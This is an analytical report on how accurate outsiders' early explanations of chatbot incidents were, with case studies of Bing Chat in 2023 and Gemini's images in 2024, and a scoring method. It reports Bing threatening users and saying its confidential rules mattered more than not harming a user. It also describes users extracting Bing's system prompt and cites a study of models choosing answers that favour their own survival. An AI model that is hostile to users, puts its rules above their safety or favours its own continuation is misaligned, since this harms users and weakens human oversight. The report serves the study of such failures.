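# How accurate are outsiders' first guesses about the causes of chatbot incidents?

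## Where a chatbot's faults can arise and how to score a guess about them

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered a question about a baseball player's salary with a passage on "white genocide" in South Africa. It gave similar replies under other unrelated posts for several hours. xAI left reporters without an answer for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and explained the behaviour late on 15 May. By then, outsiders had published their own explanations.

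Episodes like this have occurred since early 2023 at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as xAI. A chatbot misbehaves in public, people with no access to its internals offer explanations, and the developer gives its own account days or weeks later, or gives only a partial one. An early guess is an outsider's explanation dated before the developer's detailed account. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of how often early guesses turn out to be right. Such a check needs a description of the parts of a chatbot that can go wrong and a rule for deciding whether a guess is right.

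### From the base model to the reply

Several layers work together to produce a chatbot's reply. The lowest is the base model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). That text includes forum abuse and conspiracy theories as well as encyclopaedias. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that Grok's toxic output did not surprise him, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. Prejudice, false facts and out-of-date knowledge are typical faults of this layer, and they are present from the day of release rather than appearing suddenly later. When users complained in 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic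 replied that the model is a static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the reply on his blog.

A base model only continues text, and further training turns it into something that answers questions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the steps. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When the scores come from people, or from a model of people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).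 Faults from this training look like habits, such as flattery, a pet phrase or needless refusals. They usually appear with a new version of the model, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly a year. A habit may also grow a little with each version, so that no single release stands out.

Faults can also arise in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. A developer can edit it in minutes, for every user at once, without changing the model. OpenAI reported that in April 2025 it changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to tone down an over-flattering model, while putting the previous model back took around 24 hours. A bad prompt can produce a fixation on one topic, a sudden change of tone, or answers too short to be useful. A prompt's effects are hard to foresee because the model does not execute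 it the way a computer executes a program. Hall told NPR that the model is still only predicting the next word.

Image generators often use software or a language model to rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model. According to OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this prompt rewriting was used to make prompts work better and to help enforce the company's guidelines, for instance by removing the names of public figures. In a harmless example from OpenAI's current developer guide, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", and the rewritten request puts the scarf on the otter and asks for a heartwarming style with two cute, friendly animals. The user specified none of these details, and the scarf could have been the cat's. Outsiders cannot always see the rewritten text. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter for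 Google's Imagen models ran by default, but developers got the new wording back only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. Rewriting belongs to the instructions layer because it changes what the model reads, not the model itself.

Many chatbots also search the web or the posts on a social network, and add what they find to the model's input along with the question. If that text is false or hostile, the reply may repeat it. Such a fault can begin without any action by the developer, when somebody publishes a page and the search finds it. It tends to be limited to topics that trigger the search.

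The remaining layer is the serving software, meaning the code and hardware settings that run the trained model and deliver its answers. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave nonsensical answers because the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic produced incorrect results on certain configurations of GPUs, the chips that run the model, according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). The model works in numbers that stand for tokens, and the errors made it choose slightly wrong ones. Other serving faults are less obvious. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and a routing error in August 2025 affected about 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The rest were unaffected by that error, which is one reason users of the same chatbot can disagree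 about whether anything is wrong. This layer also includes the setting for how long a model reasons before it answers and the code that trims the earlier part of a conversation. Serving faults start with a software update, so they appear within minutes or hours, even if the model file has not changed.

### Why different layers produce the same symptom

All the layers act on one quantity. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and the software draws the next token with probability

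P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, sets how much chance enters the draw. Base training and further training fix how the scores depend on the text that the model reads. The system prompt, a rewritten request and search results alter that text. The serving software computes the scores and makes the draw. If the score of some word goes up by any of these routes, the reader sees more of that word, and nothing in the reply itself tells which route it was.

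A chatbot may fawn because of a reward signal or because of a new instruction in its prompt to match the user's mood. Causes in different layers can also combine. Hall's explanation of Grok depends on both a base model that had absorbed the toxic material and a prompt change that encouraged the bot to reproduce it. Unrelated faults can also look like one. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three separate changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, affected different users on different schedules in March and April 2026, and together looked like a broad, uneven decline.

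Some outside observations help narrow down the cause. If a behaviour starts suddenly, the base model is a less likely cause, and so is further training unless a new version came out that day. The remaining candidates are the prompt, the search results and the serving software. But a behaviour that had been there for months can seem to start suddenly when one popular post leads thousands of people to look for it.

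Comparing products helps more. If the same model behaves normally when developers call it through its programming interface (API) but badly in the company's app, the fault probably lies in something the app adds. Anthropic's problems in spring 2026 fit this pattern, since they affected Claude Code but not the API. Even then, an outsider could not have told from the comparison whether the prompt or a setting was to blame, and both were.

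If a chatbot uses the same odd phrase in answers to unrelated questions, search results are a less likely cause, because they vary with the question. An instruction in the prompt or a habit learned in training is more likely. An instruction tends to affect answers immediately and often, whereas a trained habit may appear in a small share of answers and persist when the prompt changes.

People misread recovery more easily than any other observation. If a fault goes away when the developer restores the old model, that is good evidence that further training caused it. If it goes away after a prompt edit, that is much weaker evidence that the prompt caused it, because an instruction can suppress a habit that came from somewhere else. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit was a patch of this kind, and so was the line it later gave its coding tool Codex to stop a model from bringing up goblins. OpenAI's *Where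 the goblins came from* (2026) traced that habit to a reward signal.

Researchers have also built tests that detect changes automatically. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model to developers). They recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of each reply, which fluctuate around a stable average as long as nothing changes. They flagged a change when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level and exceeded a fixed minimum, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. The researchers also asked providers, but xAI and Fireworks AI never answered, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details.

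Only a fraction of public endpoints return log-probabilities, but a later test uses only the output tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one ranks first. The test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a provider has swapped in a different model, using an audit that tolerates legitimate differences in how a model is served. The audit kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 plain honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

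These tools would have been of limited use in most public incidents. They monitor the APIs that developers pay for, but a chatbot in an app or on a social network has its own system prompt and often its own search. The tools would not detect a change to either.

### Marks for layer, mechanism and specific change

A guess needs separate scores for the layer, the mechanism and the specific change, because it can get the layer right and the other two wrong. The layer is the part of the system where the fault lay. The mechanism is how the fault produced the behaviour. The specific change is the edit, reward, bug or decision that triggered it. Each score comes from comparing the guess with the later account, meaning the fullest explanation available afterwards, whoever gave it.

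On each point, the guess is right if it agrees in substance with the later account. It is partly right if it names one of several contributing causes, gets the general kind right but not the particulars, or lists a few candidates that include the true one. It is wrong if it names something else, and undecided if the later account leaves the point open. A guess that makes no claim on a point gets no mark there.

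An invented case shows how the scale works. A supermarket's recipe chatbot starts putting walnuts in every dish at noon one Monday. Two weeks later, the company publishes a full account. The chatbot's system prompt had long told the model to suggest seasonal products from a list, and a faulty update that Monday left only walnuts on the list.

| Source and time | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
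|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, Monday 3 pm | "Someone added an order to the system prompt to push walnuts" | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Blogger, Monday 5 pm | "They retrained it on their sales figures" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Journalist, Monday 8 pm | "Either the prompt or the recipe search" | Partly right | No claim | No claim |
| Company, Tuesday | "A technical error affected some suggestions" | No claim | No claim | No claim |
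| Researcher, Thursday | "The prompt says to suggest seasonal products, and its list has shrunk to walnuts" | Right | Right | Partly right |

The user who posted first was right that the prompt was behind the walnuts but wrongly assumed it contained a deliberate order. The actual instruction was a general one, applied to a broken list. The researcher found the broken list but not the update that broke it. The company's Tuesday message is the developer's first statement, meaning the first public explanation of the cause from the company or from an employee speaking about the product, and it is scored on the same scale. It contains no errors because it makes almost no claims, so counting only errors would rank it above the user who found the right layer within three hours. The score therefore has to include both the number of claims and the number of hits.

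Occasionally a guess comes with a probability, which allows a finer measure, the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the user had written "80% that it's the system prompt", the score would be (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, because the claim proved true. If the fault had been in the search results, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

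People minimize their expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a person believes a claim with probability p but states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. A single score is little evidence of skill, since a careful forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. A guess without a stated probability gets marks but no Brier score, because converting a word like "probably" into a number would attribute to the poster a probability they didn't give.

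### How firm the answer is and when the guess came

Each guess is scored against a later account of the cause, and some of these accounts are much more reliable than others. The strongest confirmation is published code or a published file, such as a system prompt, which anyone can read. But the published file may not be the one that ran. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

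A detailed post-mortem, in which a developer explains what went wrong and why, ranks below that. Readers have to take the developer's word for it, but they can compare the dates and mechanisms it gives with what they saw. The details often come in a second post. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (9 September 2025) gave the affected models and dates and attributed the problems to "unrelated bugs"; the technical post-mortem followed on 17 September. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on its flattering model, likewise came a few days before the long one. Even a detailed post-mortem can be uncertain about the cause. OpenAI's long post offered an "early assessment" in which several changes "may have played a part", and a guess that matches such a tentative explanation has weaker support than one that matches a plain statement of cause.

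A bare company assertion names a cause but gives readers little or no way to check it. In May 2025, xAI attributed Grok's off-topic replies to an "unauthorized modification" of its prompt. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* called the statement far from precise about who was responsible and the technical details. A press report from unnamed sources ranks lower still because readers cannot judge the sources, though it may include details the company would rather leave out.

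The weakest grade is inference, where someone reasons from the behaviour to a cause that nobody with inside knowledge has confirmed. The 2026 tests by Chauvin and colleagues include examples of both the strongest and weakest grades. For one of the eight changed endpoints, the provider stated in its public changelog that it had redirected an old model's traffic to a different model. For two others, at other companies, the researchers could only suggest a similar swap.

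Each mark gets its own grade, because a published prompt may show which layer the fault arose in while only the company's word explains who edited the prompt and why. Companies also have an interest in the answer, since a rogue employee or an obscure bug is less embarrassing than a decision by management. A developer's first statement also has an advantage over an outsider's guess, because the same company usually writes the account used to check it.

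Timing is also scored, starting from public notice, which is the first dated post or report that describes the behaviour clearly enough to recognise it. This can be hours after the change itself. An explanation posted within 24 hours of public notice is a first-day guess. One posted later, but before the developer's detailed account, is still an early guess, though its author had more examples and perhaps a leaked prompt or the knowledge that the behaviour had stopped. In the invented case, the researcher's Thursday post did best, with three more days of evidence than the user's post.

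Some early guesses also come after the developer's first statement, and these can earn credit only for what they add to it. For example, Anthropic announced on 9 September 2025 that bugs had made Claude worse, so anyone who wrote the same thing on 12 September was repeating the announcement. Articles can also be revised after a statement. 404 Media published *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) before xAI's statement and updated it on 16 May to quote the statement, so only the original text counts as a guess.

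Some faults become apparent only as complaints gather over weeks. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. In such cases, the 24-hour window for guesses starts with the first complaint specific enough to recognise afterwards as a report of the fault, and most guesses fall outside it.

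## Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023 (Willison, *Notes from Bing Chat*, 2024). The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web before answering. Microsoft admitted users from a waiting list, and some soon posted screenshots of arguments with the chatbot. When one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus and added, "You have not been a good user." After Marvin von Hagen posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter, Bing found the tweet, called him a potential threat and told him that its rules were more important than not harming him.

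Zvi Mowshowitz collected these cases and several later ones in *AI #1*, a roundup dated 21 February. In a long conversation, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. He had spent much of the conversation coaxing it to describe a "shadow self", whereas the *Avatar* user had only wanted film times. In many of these conversations, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for it.

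The behaviour appeared before the launch, while Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India. In November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted a complaint, which the writer Gwern Branwen lists in his *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* under the title *This AI Chatbot 'Sidney' Is Misbehaving*. Strictly, public notice dates from that complaint, so none of the explanations from February 2023 is a first-day guess, although hardly anyone seems to have read the complaint at the time.

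### The first explanations

On 15 February, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gathered the screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned (further trained) the model, and wrote that he did not know the reason. He offered one "scary hypothesis", that Bing might use a new and larger base model and that such faults might be harder to train out of larger models.

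Hubinger had some evidence for the second half of this. He had worked on an Anthropic study that asked models of different sizes many test questions. Branwen later cited its finding that, before any RLHF, the two largest models chose answers favouring their own survival about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed near 50%. But another commenter noted that the study had tested models playing an assistant, which is only one of the roles a model can play. A modest shift in answers to test questions is also very different from threatening a user.

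Commenters suggested other explanations. Microsoft might have done little or no RLHF, or given its human raters different instructions. RLHF might have produced an unpleasant persona by accident, since small differences early in training can lead to very different results. The model might have been over-optimised, meaning it was trained so hard for a high score that it picked up strange habits. It might have been a small model trained to copy a larger one. One person wondered whether Microsoft had trained it to use emojis all the time, which made it write like the sort of person who does.

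Another suspected cause was the system prompt. Users had got the chatbot to print what looked like its instructions, the last of which was that Sydney should refuse requests to see or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Bing used that phrase even where "permanent" made no sense, so the prompt is a good explanation for the phrase. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the insults, because the printed rules required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and included no instruction to be hostile.

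Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed two explanations that make different predictions. He thought it more likely that Microsoft had trained the chatbot to resist manipulation, such as false corrections and attempts to extract its prompt, and that it had come to resist honest corrections too. This explanation fits the *Avatar* argument well. The other explanation was that the chatbot had learned by imitating human conversations, without any reinforcement learning, and was stubborn because the people in those conversations were.

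Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, looked at Microsoft's decisions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out his four possibilities in Communications of the ACM:

1. Bing was running a new model, possibly GPT-4, without guardrails.
2. Microsoft had found that ChatGPT's filter was too annoying in a search engine.
3. Microsoft had switched the filter off for the limited release, to learn what could go wrong.
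4. Microsoft had expected a carefully written prompt to be enough of a filter and had not foreseen the problems.

Marcus added a fifth explanation, that Microsoft had put the existing RLHF on top of a newer model, where it failed. He compared this with a DeepMind system that set records on Atari games but failed when somebody moved the paddle in *Breakout* up by a few pixels. If he was right, every new model might need its RLHF redone from scratch.

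### Branwen's hypothesis

Branwen posted the most detailed early guess on 17 February, in a comment under Hubinger's post. Two days later, Willison (2023) linked to it in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and wrote that it matched some of his own suspicions. Branwen has edited the comment several times since, but Mowshowitz quoted it at length on 21 February, and his copy preserves the wording from before Microsoft had confirmed anything.

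Branwen hypothesised that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 which Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF, and then connected to live search results. He judged it "more likely than not" that the model was some sort of GPT-4. Microsoft had called it Prometheus and said it was more powerful than ChatGPT, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, would not say whether it was GPT-4. OpenAI was rumoured to be close to releasing GPT-4. Bing also answered faster than ChatGPT, though Branwen allowed that Microsoft might just be giving each user more computing power. And Bing repeated itself in a way that reminded him of the original GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text.

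Branwen also thought that OpenAI had probably given Microsoft a copy of the model and little else, since the two companies were partners but guarded their secrets from each other. Microsoft would have had to build its own version of RLHF without OpenAI's code or its years of user feedback, and ChatGPT had been out for only two and a half months. Branwen noted that Nadella had seen Prometheus in the summer of 2022, so Microsoft had perhaps six months, but considered even that too short. Training on example dialogues is much easier, and an engineer with a hard deadline would choose it.

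Branwen reasoned that training on examples teaches a model what a conversation looks like but doesn't reward it for staying polite when the conversation turns strange. Because such a model continues the text in the most likely way, it would be helpful in an ordinary chat but would keep arguing once an argument began. Each reply also becomes part of the input for the next, so one hostile reply makes another more likely. ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd exchange, while Bing got steadily worse. Branwen suspected that the emojis and the sulking came from Microsoft's older chatbots, such as Xiaoice, which young people in China used for small talk. Training data from conversations of that kind would have contained plenty of flirting and bickering.

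Branwen had never used Bing Chat and relied on screenshots, executives' remarks, rumours and general knowledge of how companies train models. Other people in the discussion found weak points in this evidence. One observed that two earlier models without RLHF, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not repeat themselves as Bing did, so the repetition might come from poor training examples rather than from missing RLHF. Another commenter ran some of the Anthropic questions on OpenAI's models and found flattery in some of the RLHF-trained models but in none of the base models. Bing's replies were far from flattering, so this result supported Branwen's guess that its model lacked RLHF. Branwen was cautious about the result because nobody could measure Bing's tendency to flatter from screenshots that users had picked for their strangeness.

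Others doubted that the model was GPT-4. The leaked prompt gave Sydney's knowledge cutoff as 2021, the same as ChatGPT's, and one commenter took this as a sign that the model was GPT-3.5. Someone who had tried Bing found it no better than ChatGPT at simple logic. Branwen argued against the first point that if Nadella had seen the model in summer 2022, OpenAI must have collected the training text well before that.

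But Branwen then gave up his guess that the model was GPT-4. An anonymous source told him it was something else, and Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, would say only that it was the best model OpenAI had produced to date. Branwen could not reconcile the two statements. He wrote that it was probably best to assume the model was a version of GPT-3 with a good deal of extra training, and that the question did not matter much. His comment now has "I was right" near the top, so readers who stop there will miss that he abandoned the correct answer for a while.

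### Search results about the chatbot itself

The last part of Branwen's hypothesis, the live search, also made every other part harder to test. Most chatbots of the time had no access to what people were writing about them, but Bing could find a tweet within hours of its posting. If a user asked about Sydney, the search might return descriptions of Sydney threatening people, and the model would then write a reply that matched them. The user might post that reply, adding to what later searches could return.

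Several of the screenshots show the first part of this loop. Bing threatened von Hagen after a search turned up his tweet. Another user asked Bing to translate a text about the chatbot, having removed the passage that mentioned it. Bing found the original page anyway, refused to translate the text and protested that it was not sick or violent. The Associated Press conversation began to go wrong when the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes.

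A commenter pointed out that Meta's BlenderBot 3 had been able to search the web since August 2022 without causing similar trouble. Branwen found that BlenderBot used a small search engine called Mojeek. Searching for "Microsoft Sydney" there returned mostly old pages unrelated to the chatbot, while nearly all of Bing's results were about it.

Branwen later warned that Bing was retrieving his comment, along with posts by another experimenter known as Janus, and that anyone testing an explanation on replies from after 16 February should allow for this. Bing might be repeating Branwen when it told a tester that it was GPT-4, or copying a leaked version from the web when it printed its system prompt. One commenter took care to extract the prompt without letting Bing search. Repeating a test a day later did not help much, because the search results would have changed.

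Microsoft was changing the product at the same time. One reader of Hubinger's post proposed a test of whether Bing would put its rules ahead of a user's life. The tester would claim that seeing the name of the lead actor in *Transformers* would be fatal, then bring up a subject that usually provoked the chatbot. Someone tried this in about five conversations. Bing never gave the name, but in most of them it responded as if offended and ended the conversation, apparently using a feature Microsoft had introduced that day. By then the test's design was also on a public page that Bing could find.

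The complaint from November 2022 came before the publicity. In what appear to be logs from that month, Sydney responded badly when a user said that another AI was better. Bing's search had no famous screenshots to find at that point, so search results about Sydney cannot have started the hostility. At most, they made it worse and gave it new targets.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft first explained the replies in a blog post about a week after the launch. It said that long chat sessions could confuse the model and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Much of the post covered other topics, such as live sports scores, and one of Hubinger's commenters was astonished at how little of it addressed the threats. Narayanan told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" to suggest that the failures were just a matter of tone.

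Parakhin went further on Twitter, writing that long conversations had "a tagging issue" and the model mixed up who had said what. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn it is. If a user was rude for several turns, the model could begin to predict the user's next message instead of replying. Starting a new conversation fixed the problem because it removed the argument from the text. He also wrote that most people sent only one to three messages per chat, and that Microsoft had discovered the problem in longer chats only recently. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per chat and 50 a day. Parakhin called the length limit the fastest fix rather than the best one.

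This account largely overlaps with Branwen's. A base model continues both sides of a dialogue, and further training is supposed to teach it to keep to its own side, so a lightly trained model would be more likely to confuse the two. But "a tagging issue" could also mean a bug in the serving software that inserts the markers, and Parakhin did not say which he meant.

Long sessions and mirrored tone could explain many of the screenshots. One user had only one defensive exchange in a week of chatting with Bing, mostly about ordinary searches, and thought most of the published prompts would have annoyed a person too. But these causes are a poor explanation for the refused translation, which seems to have followed one polite request. Parakhin's statement that the attacks were a surprise is hard to accept in full. He wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia,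 with no complaints of this type, but Gupta had complained the previous November.

### What Microsoft confirmed and what it did not

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The same day, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had been running on it all along, which GeekWire said people had "largely assumed". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version" of the model. This is the company's own claim, but it is specific, and OpenAI could have contradicted it.

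The announcement established which model Bing used but did not explain why Bing had threatened people. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) quoted OpenAI's statement that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer. That work would have begun in mid-September 2022, six months before the release, so it overlapped with the development of Bing. An early copy of GPT-4 could have included much of the safety work or none of it. Branwen concluded that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot from partway through training, perhaps from before any RLHF. Bing had seemed to him less clever than the GPT-4 in OpenAI's published results, which an unfinished model would explain.

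Branwen now describes the absence of RLHF as confirmed. The claim rests on three kinds of evidence.

Branwen's first reason for suspecting that Microsoft had not used RLHF was its absence from Sarah Bird's account of the safety work. Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described that work in some detail at the launch, and Branwen thought she would have mentioned RLHF if Microsoft had used it. She said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model "through fine-tuning". It had also made the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations, then used the model to sort the results into good and bad. Branwen doubted that a model with ChatGPT's training would play a hostile user so readily. But many people in the field count RLHF as a kind of fine-tuning, as one of them told him in the same discussion, and Microsoft could have run the simulations on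 a different version of the model from the one it put into Bing.

The second is Parakhin's wording. In February he remarked that Microsoft could make Bing either creative or factual but struggled to get both, and that it was adding a control for this. Branwen took the control to be something like the temperature setting, and thought that only a team without RLHF would rely on it for safety. Parakhin had already written that it was not exactly temperature, and a reader's comment under *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* (2023) links to a later tweet in which he rejected the idea. On 1 March, asked what the control changed, Parakhin listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among other things. Branwen read this as a hint that earlier versions had only been fine-tuned. It more plainly suggests that at least some of Bing's models had RLHF by 1 March. That leaves open whether they had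 it in early February and, if anything, counts slightly against Branwen's guess.

The third and best piece of evidence is a Wall Street Journal article by Dotan and Seetharaman from later in 2023. People familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and had said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Microsoft released it anyway. This supports Branwen's claims that the model was an early GPT-4, that the release was rushed and that the model lacked training. However, the sources were anonymous, and "more training" does not imply that there had been no RLHF. A model that had a few weeks of RLHF and needed several more months would fit the article equally well.

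Branwen inferred that Bing Chat's launch model had no RLHF, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have said so. The model probably had much less RLHF than ChatGPT.

| Part of Branwen's hypothesis | Mark | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Bing ran on an early GPT-4 | Right, though he later leaned away from it | Microsoft's statement, and press sources |
| Microsoft rushed the launch | Right | Press report from unnamed sources |
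| It tuned the model on sample dialogues | Undecided | Microsoft mentioned fine-tuning but not the data |
| The model had no RLHF | Undecided | Press report of too little training, and inference |
| Live search results contributed | Partly right | Inference from screenshots |

No post-mortem exists for this incident, so the later account is pieced together from Microsoft's statement of 14 March, the Wall Street Journal article and what Parakhin wrote. On that basis, the main fault was too little further training, which long conversations exposed. Parakhin's explanation has no row below because it is part of the later account, and marking it against that account would be circular.

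| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Larger base model, with faults that are harder to train out | Partly right | Undecided | No claim |
| Hubinger's commenters | Several faults in training, or the system prompt | Partly right | Undecided | No claim |
| Pfau | Training against manipulation spread too far, or the model copied stubborn people | Right | Undecided | No claim |
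| Branwen | Hurried tuning of an early GPT-4 without RLHF, plus live search | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Narayanan | Four reasons for missing guardrails | Partly right | No claim | Partly right |
| Marcus | Old RLHF failed on a newer model | Right | Undecided | Undecided |
| Microsoft's first-week post | Long sessions and mirrored tone | No claim | Partly right | No claim |

Hubinger noticed the poor fine-tuning but looked for the cause in the base model. OpenAI's release of a more thoroughly trained GPT-4 in March suggests that the base model alone was not enough to make a chatbot hostile. Branwen was rated "partly right" on the mechanism for describing a model that continues an argument because arguments usually continue, which is close to what Parakhin described. On the specific change, he was right that Microsoft had launched too early, but whether it skipped the step he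 thought it had is still in doubt.

Narayanan's list was partly right, since the first and fourth possibilities fit what came out later. He was less careful when he told the Associated Press that Microsoft had "decided to remove those guardrails". If the Wall Street Journal's sources were right, the problem was that the guardrails were unfinished.

### Two prediction markets

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and disputed facts, had markets on two of the questions about Bing. A market's price can be read as the traders' collective estimate of the probability. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by an employee of the site, reports that the market on whether Bing was using GPT-4 stayed at a "stubborn 50-60%". Bing was using GPT-4, so the market's Brier score was 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 60%, at best a little better than guessing at even odds.

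That is a poor result for something people had supposedly "largely assumed". The traders may have been weighing the same contradictory hints that made Branwen change his mind. The employee also met two people who claimed to be trading on Manifold's GPT-4 markets with inside information. One of them had lost heavily when the release was delayed. If anyone with such information traded on the Bing question, they did not move the price far.

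The other market, Pfau's, was about the cause itself. He set it up to find out how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and invited other readers to add explanations and bet on them. The GPT-4 question was bound to have a clear answer once Microsoft named the model, but Pfau's could be answered only if Microsoft or OpenAI described the training, and the little that either has disclosed is not enough to tell his two explanations apart. No report of how the market was settled has turned up, so it gets no Brier score.

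## Gemini's historical images, February 2024

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943. Within about two days, several writers proposed the same technical cause, which Google seems never to have publicly confirmed.

Complaints about Gemini's images of people spread on X on the evening of Tuesday 20 February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini became able to generate them. The first widely shared examples were not historical. According to 9to5Google, the post that drew attention to the issue showed requests for Australian, American, British and German women, and each request had produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, replied that the results were not incorrect.

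Other users then asked for historical figures. A request for a Founding Father of America produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial clothes, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Adi Robertson described asking for a US senator from the 1800s and getting what appeared to be Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. Some examples were less clearly wrong, since archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

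Google apologised on Wednesday 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday morning. On Friday it published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president.

The viral pictures are a poor guide to how often this happened, because people shared the strangest ones. The Associated Press could not verify the prompts behind them (*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, WSVN). Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter got pictures of white people from six ordinary requests, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple. Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" on Wednesday produced groups of almost exclusively white men. Google had promised an immediate fix by then, so these tests may not show what Gemini was doing on Tuesday.

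### Why outsiders suspected prompt rewriting

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post an example of how rewriting might work. A user types "portrait of a chef", software adds a term, and the image model receives "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". The software might choose the term at random or add several terms at once. For a chef, the result is an ordinary picture. If the software changes a request for a medieval British king in the same way, the image model receives an explicit instruction to draw a king who never existed, and follows it.

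OpenAI had done something similar in July 2022. Users of its image generator DALL-E 2 had complained that "CEO" usually produced white men. OpenAI announced a change "applied at the system level" for requests that mentioned people without giving their race or gender. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes the method as inserting words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into the request without showing the user. Ars Technica had also noticed signs of this method in Meta's image generator in December 2023.

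OpenAI's condition helps to explain how such a system could fail on historical requests. A request for "a 1943 German soldier" does not name a race, so a rule that checks only for explicit mentions would treat race as unspecified. The date and nationality imply the soldier's race, but software has to be designed to take them into account.

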